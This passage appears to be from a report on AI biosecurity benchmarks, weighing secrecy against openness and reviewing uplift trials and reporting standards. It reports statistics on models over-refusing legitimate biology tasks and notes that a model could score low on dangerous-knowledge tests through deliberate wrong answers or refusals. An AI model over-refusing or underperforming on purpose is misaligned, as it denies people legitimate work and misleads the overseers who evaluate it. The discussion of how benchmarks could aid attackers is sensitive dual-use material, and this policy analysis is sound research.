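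Adversaries rarely explain what prompted them, but there are reasons not to take Zawahiri's explanation entirely at face value. Al-Qaeda already had a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s. Former CIA director George Tenet traced the group's interest to a different event, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Zawahiri may have been thinking of US defence secretary William Cohen, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and described how many people the same amount of anthrax could kill.

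The programme also shows that a group whose attention has been drawn to a weapon may still be far from able to make it. It had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest approach. The first specialist couldn't obtain a disease-causing strain, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A second continued the work until the US-led invasion in 2001 forced the group to abandon its laboratory. The Belfer Center gives a more alarming account, describing the anthrax project as a plot on the scale of the September 11 attacks. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further along than intelligence agencies first estimated.

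Cohen's warning resembles a benchmark only loosely. He told a television audience that an entire class of weapon was powerful, whereas a benchmark reaches mostly specialists and doesn't usually include claims that anything is easy. AI companies and governments have also talked publicly about biological weapons for years, so another benchmark would hardly reveal that the subject worries them, but it could reveal which topics within it worry them most. SecureBio protects that information by referring to one of BioTIER's topics only by a code.

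In another passage of the message, Zawahiri wrote that a book he had been reading on these weapons had led him to several journal articles and other books, which he asked his colleague to obtain. This is a closer parallel to a benchmark, because he was using experts' references as a reading list. Someone could do the same with WMDP's restricted collection of biology papers or with any benchmark that cites its sources.

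### Test items as training data

A developer could also train a model on a published test. The best evidence that the choice of training data matters comes from models of genetic or protein sequences, not ordinary language. The developers of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain viral data, and both models then performed worse on tasks involving those viruses. After researchers later trained Evo 2 further on data from 110 viruses that infect people, it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that can evade immunity, according to Chan and colleagues.

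The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. Its paper *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* reports that filtering the training data of protein models removes the targeted abilities and largely spares the others, but that further training may bring the targeted abilities back.

These results do not apply directly to a benchmark, because a biological model learns general patterns from sequence data, while a benchmark contains separate facts. A benchmark is also small. If each of WMDP's 3,668 items runs to 75 words, the whole test has about 275,000 words, while developers train language models on trillions. In the contamination experiment described earlier, a few thousand leaked items raised scores considerably, but the researchers measured those scores on the same items. A model that trains on a dangerous test will probably learn its answers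 without becoming much better at the rest of the subject.

Deliberately training a model on the benchmark is a more serious possibility, because someone could use the answer key to grade thousands of the model's attempts automatically. But anyone able to do this could also train on research papers, which contain far more information. The benchmark would mainly save them the work of writing good questions.

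### Graded access to pathogen data

If the data determine what a model can do, governments could control the most dangerous data instead of trying to fix each model. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls as the risk rises:

| Level | Data it covers | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
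| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular use |
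| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced traits of this kind | Users who have passed advance screening |

At the top two levels, researchers would run their code on the data inside a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. This resembles the sealed test but protects a dataset instead of a benchmark. The rules would cover only newly created data and would apply to privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants. An independent board would write the rules, and researchers would be guaranteed a decision by a set deadline and the right to appeal it.

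More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it".

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a researcher at the University of Virginia argues that the scheme could fail in an emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew that the new coronavirus would cause a pandemic. Scientists shared its genome on 10 January, and vaccine makers were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel might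 not have met by then.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They assign higher levels to data on what a virus does than to plain genetic sequences, yet some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If those predictions keep improving, the levels will need revision. The scheme also depends on every country with major biology laboratories adopting similar rules.

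The levels don't cover question-and-answer tests, but test makers could grade their items the same way and publish those with the lowest grade. The COVID-19 objection would be much weaker, since vaccine makers don't need a benchmark's answer key. Deadlines and appeals would also help the doctoral student who now depends on a test maker's judgement of her track record.

### Why cybersecurity tests are easier to publish

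Cybersecurity test makers often publish exercises based on real software flaws that developers have already fixed. WMDP also took a more relaxed approach to cybersecurity, screening those questions less heavily than the ones on biology and chemistry.

Ease of misuse doesn't explain the difference. Lewis and colleagues observe that one person could exploit a flaw in banking software, while only a state or a state-like organization could build a nuclear weapon. By that measure, cybersecurity tests should be among the most dangerous to publish.

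A better explanation is that defenders can remove the weakness. Once a company issues a fix, a description of the flaw is useless against any computer that has the fix, and security teams can study the description to find similar mistakes. Publication still carries a risk because some people never update their software, but the risk shrinks as more people install the fix.

A weakness in the human body can't be fixed with a quick update, as one in software often can. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed even vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could do the same with smallpox. Some experts welcomed the paper because it showed that a vaccine might not be enough and prompted work on drugs. But drugs take years to develop, and the published method can be used in the meantime. Poisons present the same difficulty, though Pannu and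 colleagues note that the harm from toxins is limited because they don't spread from person to person.

The risk of publishing a benchmark therefore depends more on whether the flaws it covers have been patched than on its subject. In cybersecurity, the custom is to patch a flaw before making it public. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, applies this custom to the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and argues that it would be worrying if someone made a flaw in that software public without a patch. A cybersecurity test built on unpatched flaws would also be hazardous to publish. So would one that taught a general method for finding new flaws, because a patch closes only the flaw it was written for.

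### Whether capable models make secrecy pointless

The argument that a would-be attacker could ask a model instead of reading a benchmark has become stronger as models have improved. Models, including some that anyone can download, now outscore expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. But Pannu (2025) told Congress in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* that the latest models refuse requests about designing, making or spreading biological weapons, though they answer many biology questions.

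AI models vary widely in how often they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, 2026) gave 19 leading models the same 141 biology prompts, ranging from benign to dual-use, and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Half of the 18 models examined for partial answers tended to hedge and then help with the riskiest prompts, which a simple count of refusals misses. Wintermute and colleagues found a similar spread on their research tasks, and nearly every setup they tested refused legitimate tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards.

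An attacker needs only one permissive model, so strict refusals elsewhere offer limited protection. But that model's answers also have to be right. Suppose a project depends on five facts and a model gets each one right 55% of the time, about the score of the best downloadable models on the text-only virology questions. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is about 5% (0.55⁵). A published answer key would correct any wrong answers. Without it, the attacker wouldn't know which ones were wrong, and a single expert might not either, since the virologists got most of these questions wrong.

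Keeping a question secret achieves very little if every permissive model answers it reliably, but such a question is also nearly useless for comparing models. The questions that models still get wrong are the most informative for testers, and their answers are the hardest for an attacker to get elsewhere. Test makers therefore can't count on better models to make the best questions safe to publish until those questions are no longer useful.

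Better models may make a benchmark's questions more useful to an attacker. Zhang found that models working alone often outperformed novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as well as they could. A list of precise, expert-written questions could help novices use the models better. A model can also suggest questions, but a novice would have trouble judging which ones matter.

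### How to measure the effect

None of these uplift studies measured how much people learn from a benchmark, because they gave people a model instead of an answer sheet. Researchers could measure this safely using piano tuning as the subject. They would recruit people who had never tuned a piano and give everyone eight hours to study with the internet. Half would also have a language model. Within each half, a third would see no test, a third the tuners' questions, and a third the questions with the answers.

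Everyone would then take a new written test without materials. Its questions would have different answers from the first set, so memorising the answer sheet wouldn't be enough. Each participant would also tune one octave of a real piano while an electronic tuner measured the errors. This would show whether any gain carried over to practical skill.

Comparing people who saw only the questions with people who saw nothing would show how much the questions teach. Any further gain among people who also saw the answers would show how much the answers add. If that gain were large for people without a model and close to zero for people with one, the result would support the claim that capable models make secrecy pointless.

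If written scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the study would need about 63 participants per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. To test whether a model changes the value of the answers by 10 points, it would need about twice as many per group, or roughly 750 people in total.

Piano tuning is well documented online, so the study might underestimate how much people would learn from a test about a subject that experts rarely write about. Researchers could repeat it with a harmless craft whose practitioners publish very little. They could also train a small open model on the tuners' test, train another copy on the same amount of ordinary text about pianos, and compare the two on the new questions.

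## Whether safe stand-in questions measure dangerous knowledge

Removing the most sensitive questions from a test makes it safer to publish, but may remove what the test was meant to measure. The remaining questions cover neighbouring subjects, so the score indicates dangerous knowledge only if models that do well on those subjects also tend to know the dangerous material. The WMDP paper tested this assumption once, on a small scale. Critics add that even a perfect score on written questions wouldn't show that a model can help someone do laboratory work.

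### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues checked the public biology questions against the 122 they had kept private. If the public questions are a good proxy, a model's scores on the two sets should rise and fall together.

Li and colleagues tested two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on both sets before and after applying CUT, the first version of their unlearning method. On the public biology questions, Zephyr's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi's from 76.3% to 30.9%. They report "similar accuracy" on the private set each time, but show those scores only in a chart. They conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

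This is encouraging, but 122 questions can't measure accuracy very precisely. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The private set has 122 questions, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and a model with that score might know anywhere from 41% to 59% of such material. Reducing the margin to three points would take almost 1,070 questions.

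The check also has fewer useful comparisons than it seems to. After unlearning, both models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that guesses will get similar scores on any two four-option tests. The only useful comparisons are therefore the two from before unlearning, both from models released in 2023.

The fall in the private scores is also weak evidence that the public questions are especially close to the dangerous material. CUT removed harmless virology knowledge too, so Zephyr would probably have done worse on almost any virology test.

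Both sets were also multiple-choice questions from the same project. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues say they show that models with lower WMDP scores are "less capable for malicious use", but the experiment they cite for this compares only quiz scores.

Whoever holds the 122 questions could now do a much better check with little effort, by running them on fifty models of varying ability and publishing only how closely the private scores follow the public ones. That would reveal almost nothing about the questions. They should also give the models an ordinary biology exam. If scores on that exam predicted the private scores as well as the public scores did, WMDP would be measuring general ability in biology.

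### Answering without seeing the question

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that models can often pick WMDP's right answers without reading the questions. They gave three open models only the four answer options for each of the 1,273 biology questions in the current version. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. All three chose the right option on 405 questions (31.8%), while three models guessing independently would do that on about 20.

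Choosing the longest option scores 46%. People who write multiple-choice questions often word the correct answer more carefully than the wrong ones, which makes it longer. The best of the three scores came from Llama 3.3 70B. Memorisation is unlikely to explain that score, because the model's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP's release.

Some of the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues call "shortcut-exploitable" probably also measure knowledge. Suppose the four options for a question in a piano quiz are "strings go sharp when loosened", "piano hammers are bare brass", "two strings at nearly the same pitch pulse" and "a piano has exactly 88 strings". Someone who knows pianos can choose the third without seeing the question, because it is the only true statement.

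The team's main experiment supports this reading. They trained models from scratch, with and without filters that removed documents related to biological threats, and compared their scores on the two groups of questions:

| Training data | Score on the 405 shortcut questions | Score on the other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 49.1% | 34.7% |

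The strong filter lowered the score by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by less than nine on the rest. If the model had answered the shortcut questions only by picking the longest option, removing biology documents would hardly have affected its score on them. But the strongly filtered model still got almost half of the shortcut questions right, so its score on the full test overstates its knowledge.

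These shortcuts further weaken the 122-question check. The private questions probably contain the same clues, since the two sets have a common origin. If they do, a model's scores on the two sets would be similar partly because it can use the clues in both.

They also cast doubt on the low scores after unlearning. After RMU, Yi-34B scored 30.7% on the current biology questions, well below the 46% it would get by always picking the longest option. A model that had only lost some biology knowledge should still be able to compare the options. RMU seems to have damaged the model's ability to handle multiple-choice questions at all, which fits the later finding that a model treated with RMU still gave some harmful detail when it answered in its own words.

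Better formats can reduce the problem. O'Brien and colleagues also scored each option separately so the model couldn't compare them, and their filtered models then did no better than chance. Other test makers have switched to written answers. On *LABBench2* (2026), a revision of a general biology research test called LAB-Bench, models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original. The new version has both open-ended answers and more realistic tasks, so harder tasks may explain part of the drop.

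### From written answers to laboratory work

Even a test that models couldn't pass by using shortcuts would measure only what a model can write. Marshall and colleagues distinguish knowledge tests such as WMDP from tests of applied skill, such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and from studies of whether AI helps people perform real tasks. Studies of real tasks provide the most direct evidence, but they are slow, expensive and ethically constrained, so they can't replace tests that developers run on every new model.

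Liu and colleagues tried ABC-Bench's robot-programming task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had to program a robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine procedure in biology, using a harmless commercial kit. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, photographs of the robot's deck and a list of what each container held. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the program. When the program failed to compile, the assistant passed back the exact error message, and the model consistently fixed the error in one attempt.

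All three attempts produced the correct DNA, which the team confirmed by sequencing. The model did better in the laboratory than in the benchmark's simulation, probably because it didn't always check its work in the simulation. In this case the written test underestimated practical ability. But three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and the procedure was well documented and a robot did the handling.

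Models do worse when they have to decide what to do. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), an unrelated test despite its name, gave five AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked for the next step. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but they rarely chose the right next experiment on their own. Each agent attempted each task only once, so small differences between their scores mean little.

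Existing tests may also be too tidy to reflect everyday laboratory work, which involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a 100-task benchmark in November 2026, notes that many tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers.

### The randomised laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* provides the most direct evidence on whether written scores predict practical help. In its trial, 153 novices could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,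 with their safety classifiers switched off. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models available included o3, which had outscored most of the expert virologists on VCT.

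The partial results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

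So few people completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them. At the completion rate they observed in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The design could have biased the result either way. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone working in secret would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the steps into one continuous project. But they weren't allowed to study outside the sessions, and a determined attacker could spend much longer than eight weeks. Many participants also made limited use of the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

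In Zhang's study, novices with AI models scored 27.7% on VCT, above the expert virologists' average, while novices without them scored 5.1%. A novice with a model can therefore score as well as an expert on a written test, but the laboratory trial found no clear improvement in finishing the work.

### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skills that a model can't teach in writing. A reanalysis of the trial from November 2026 suggests that bad advice also contributed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports work by SecureBio and RAND, a US research institute, on the DNA assembly task. Before the hands-on part, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer.

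The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had requested several candidates at once. Their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people who requested any materials used the wrong pieces, and another four used the wrong method. That left only 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve people assembled the DNA correctly, so the success rate in the practical part was as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count, which had made the practical work look like the main obstacle.

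The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with the right pieces. Still, the reanalysis weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the main barrier. It also shows another gap in the written tests, because models that outscored virologists on expert-written questions gave novices wrong advice about a problem that needed no laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do, and novices write many such prompts.

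They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. No comparable laboratory trial with those models appears to have been published. Researchers still disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. Chan and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that carrying out the physical work remains a substantial barrier. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills.

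A newer study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested planning instead of laboratory work. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with or without a model, and experts graded them without knowing which were which. The experts sometimes rated the instructions in the AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement over ordinary internet research only for radiological weapons. Even in a test of written plans, then, expert-quality text doesn't show that the model gave the user a real advantage.

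### Epoch AI's critique

In June 2025, before the laboratory trial began, Epoch AI reviewed the biological-risk tests of eight AI developers and concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Quiz-style benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already scored close to the maximum on most of the public benchmarks, with VCT the main exception.

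Many of the other tests were too poorly described to interpret. In one Anthropic trial, for example, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. That would require a score of 125%, but Anthropic hadn't explained whether scores could exceed 100%. Epoch AI accepts that some secrecy protects dangerous information, but disclosing a scoring range would pose little danger.

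Epoch AI also found that the tests didn't fully address the objections of the most sceptical experts, who emphasise hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already called for more precise accounts of how a model would increase the risk of physical harm, and for controlled tests under realistic conditions. But Epoch AI thinks this standard is very demanding, perhaps too demanding, because such studies are hard to carry out reliably and regularly.

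Anthropic had conceded part of the argument in its report on Claude Opus 4, writing that it was unsure how better test results translate into real-world help. It had introduced stricter protections for that model as a precaution because it could no longer rule out the risk, a decision Epoch AI considers largely justified. Anthropic also said it was funding longer studies of laboratory skills. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' safety body, helped pay for the trial that began two weeks after the critique appeared.

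### Low scores and high scores

Like the WMDP team, Epoch AI considers a low score more informative than a high one. For example, suppose 30% of new models have some dangerous knowledge. Of those, 90% pass a proxy test, but so do 60% of the models without it, because the questions only test related knowledge. Failing the test then lowers the chance that a model has the dangerous knowledge from 30% to about 10%, while passing raises it only to about 39%.

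Passing becomes even less informative as models improve. If 99% of models with the dangerous knowledge and 95% of those without it pass, a pass raises the probability that a model has the knowledge only from 30% to 31%. A high score therefore can't show that the model knows the material the test makers removed or could guide a novice through using it. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes the argument that follows from such results, in which some people treat a model's biology scores as a warning and others reply that the tests measure only how well it repeats facts anyone could have Googled.

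Even when refusals and unlearning haven't distorted it, a low score reflects only what the model can recall by itself. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. An agent that can search the web might therefore fail WMDP from memory and still find and explain the same information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the extra danger may be limited, since a person could use the search tool without the model.

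## Whether outsiders can trust a score they cannot reproduce

Suppose the piano tuners announce that a new model scored 40% on their private exam. Nobody outside can rerun the exam, and the number alone means very little. A score of 40% is worse than guessing if the questions are true-or-false, but impressive if working tuners average 22%. The model may also have refused half the questions. In a few sentences, the tuners could report the question format, the average score of working tuners and the number of refusals without teaching anyone to tune a piano.

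Test makers and their critics disagree about how much of a withheld test the makers must describe before its result counts as evidence. Without enough detail, readers can only take the developer's word for the result, but too much detail begins to reveal the knowledge that the makers withheld the test to protect.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025, the leading AI companies proposed an answer through their safety body. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the details of a biological test by who should see them:

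| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The research question, general subject, type of test, models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings and limitations, plus full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and an outline of how testers strengthened the model |
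| 3 | Parties responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer or a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets |

Anyone who wants to share information with a wider audience must first establish with high confidence that sharing it won't create an information or attention hazard. The tier can also depend on the results. A main finding is normally public, but not if it confirms a new biological threat. Information about a weakness in a model can move to a wider tier once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set time such as 12 months.

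The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether developers should publish the details of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Many wanted the details published, while others feared that they would help people misuse the model. The Forum put these details in the second tier and suggested that developers could at least tell the public how many hours they had spent on elicitation.

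Some experts also want developers to be more open in all respects when they claim that a model lacks a capability. They reason that a model without the capability offers little to misuse, and that outsiders need the details to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

This reasoning works for details about the model but not for the test questions. Readers learn just as much from a question about a dangerous procedure if the model got it wrong. The extra openness would be most useful for elicitation, because a poor prompt or a high refusal rate can give a capable model a low score.

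The proposal reflects the thinking of the Forum's member companies. These companies benefit from reassuring results, and under these tiers they would also largely decide which details are too dangerous to publish.

### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned the problem into a checklist. It applies to model reports, also called model cards or system cards, in which developers describe the safety testing of a new model. The team, which included two SecureBio researchers, consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The resulting standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

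| Group | Number of criteria | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, with a sample question |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, and how the makers checked the answer key |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts and tools |
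| Model performance | 3 | Average scores, margins of error and the number of runs |
| Comparison scores | 5 | How human experts did, and who they were |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have led to a different conclusion |

A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting it partly, and nothing otherwise. All the information has to be in the report itself, so a developer can't rely on readers to look up the experts' scores in another paper.

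McCaslin and colleagues offer two ways to handle hazardous detail. One is for the developer to black out the sensitive parts of a sample question. In an exam on piano tuning, for example, the redacted question might read "Describe how to correct [REDACTED] in a [REDACTED] piano", followed by a good answer with its four steps removed and a note that they ran to 600 words. Readers would learn that the exam asks for a long procedure rather than a single fact, without learning the procedure itself.

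If even that reveals too much, the developer can give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The developer then loses no points for the omission. Readers still have to trust that the body looked carefully, but it has much less to gain from a reassuring result than the developer does.

The standard also encourages developers to say in advance how they will interpret a score. In one of the team's examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, while a higher score is only minor evidence of that skill. A developer that has published this rule can't raise the threshold to 65% after its model scores 62%.

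STREAM grades the reporting rather than the test, so a thorough report on a bad test can meet every criterion. A report on WMDP could do so without mentioning the shortcuts in the benchmark's answer options, which O'Brien and colleagues found because they had the questions. Good documentation lets readers check for problems they already know about, but it is a poor substitute for access to the test when nobody has noticed the problem yet.

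### What the 2025 reports left out

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's three researchers had all helped write STREAM, and they invited the companies to dispute the grades. They chose these reports, all published before STREAM, because they were among the most detailed available.

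Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another, and the Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19.

OpenAI's o3 results could have misled readers about progress because they came without a warning that an easier test format might have stopped distinguishing between good models. OpenAI had given o3 an early version of SecureBio's virology test, with one right answer to choose per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better. When SecureBio tested both models in its own format, which requires selecting every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method.

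Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When the researchers added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. This comparison needs care because the virologists had taken the harder version of their test.

The seven criteria that nobody met include giving a sample question, fully describing the elicitation, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for example, described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan.

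Safety explains only some of these gaps. A sample question can be hazardous, though a developer can black out parts of it. Elicitation details might help an attacker or a competitor. But a developer can state which results would have raised the risk rating without revealing any biology. The researchers suggest that developers may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which makes it hard to write a firm rule in advance. They would accept a list of warning signs that the developer could later revise.

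### Reports from 2026

Newer reports fill some of the gaps. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes seven biology and chemistry tests of its own and gives expert scores for four and thresholds for several. For instance, a 30% jump in general biochemistry would have prompted further investigation, and the actual gain was 1.35 points.

The biology section still has no sample question. OpenAI says it tried "a variety of elicitation methods" but doesn't list them. It also doesn't explain which combination of results would have changed its overall classification. Two of the tests require written answers, but OpenAI doesn't say in this section who or what marked them.

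The virology test is still hard to interpret. OpenAI used 350 questions from SecureBio, called the test multiple choice, and reported that every model beat the experts' 22.1%. Those experts had to find every correct statement. If GPT-5.5 had to choose only one answer, as o3 did, its task was easier than theirs and the comparison makes it look better than it should. OpenAI didn't specify the format in the text of the card. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) listed a "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting" test, and a similar label in the earlier card would have told readers which format was used.

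Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a downloadable programming model, discloses much more about elicitation, including the model's settings and the six prompts Meta tried on its text-only multiple-choice tests. On the text-only virology questions, the model scored between 20.2% and 24.0% depending on the prompt, while the experts scored 22%. The choice of prompt could therefore decide whether the model appeared above or below the experts, although these differences are smaller than Meta's margin of error of about six points.

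Meta also publishes margins of error and refusal rates for its biology tests, but no sample questions from the private tests. It acknowledges that it did not test the model after retraining for misuse, a serious omission for a model that anyone can download and modify.

Meta's report gives the size of WMDP's biology section as 1,273 questions in one place and 1,283 in another. Because WMDP is public, anyone can download it and find that the first number is right. If Meta had made the same mistake about one of its private tests, readers might have noticed the contradiction but couldn't have resolved it.

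Some of the newest tests are even harder for outsiders to repeat. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict the outcome of an experiment. OpenAI, which describes the test as exploratory, collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. This makes contamination very unlikely, and outsiders may be able to check the answers once the academics publish. But with only 21 results, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 points if each prediction counted simply as right or wrong.

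Incomplete reports can still be useful to critics. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the expertise needed for an advanced weapons project. The group didn't need the test questions to report that, to its knowledge, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for that risk in May 2026, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Private questions and public design

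People who want fully public benchmarks argue that openness lets anyone reproduce a result, exposes bias and stops well-connected companies from gaining an advantage. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. Supporters of secrecy reply that a score anyone can reproduce is useless if the model has memorised the answers. GPT-4, for example, once solved all ten of a set of older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones.

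The Stanford-led paper *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proposes, as a compromise, keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, the answers and the rules for turning replies into a score. The design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions exam. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Similarly, when the US standards institute NIST tests face-recognition software, it keeps the test images secret but publishes its methods and results. NIST also has no product to sell. Scale AI, one of the companies behind WMDP, has a harder time earning trust for its private leaderboards because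 it also sells training data to AI developers.

Truong and colleagues are concerned with contamination, but their case for private questions is even stronger when the questions themselves are dangerous. The other half of their proposal is harder to apply to dangerous knowledge. The College Board can compare each year's scores with the grades students later earn, but nobody has a similar record for dangerous knowledge. The closest thing, the laboratory trial with novices, found no clear link between a model's high test scores and practical help. The makers of a virology test can publish what it is supposed to measure, but they have little evidence that it does so.

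Truong and colleagues' proposal also conflicts with STREAM over scoring. It would hide the scoring rules to make the test harder to game, while STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, would have developers describe them. STREAM's approach is better for tests of dangerous knowledge, because a developer that wants its model to look harmless can get a low score through wrong answers or refusals, without knowing anything about the scoring.

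Neither approach rules out selective reporting. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two replies, and published only the strongest. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a developer would be tempted to publish the weakest. Suppose 27 equally capable versions average 50%, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of five points. The lowest score will typically be about 40%. A reader who sees only that score can't tell that it is the lowest of 27, so the report should state the exact version tested and the number of runs.

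### SecureBio's results beside OpenAI's

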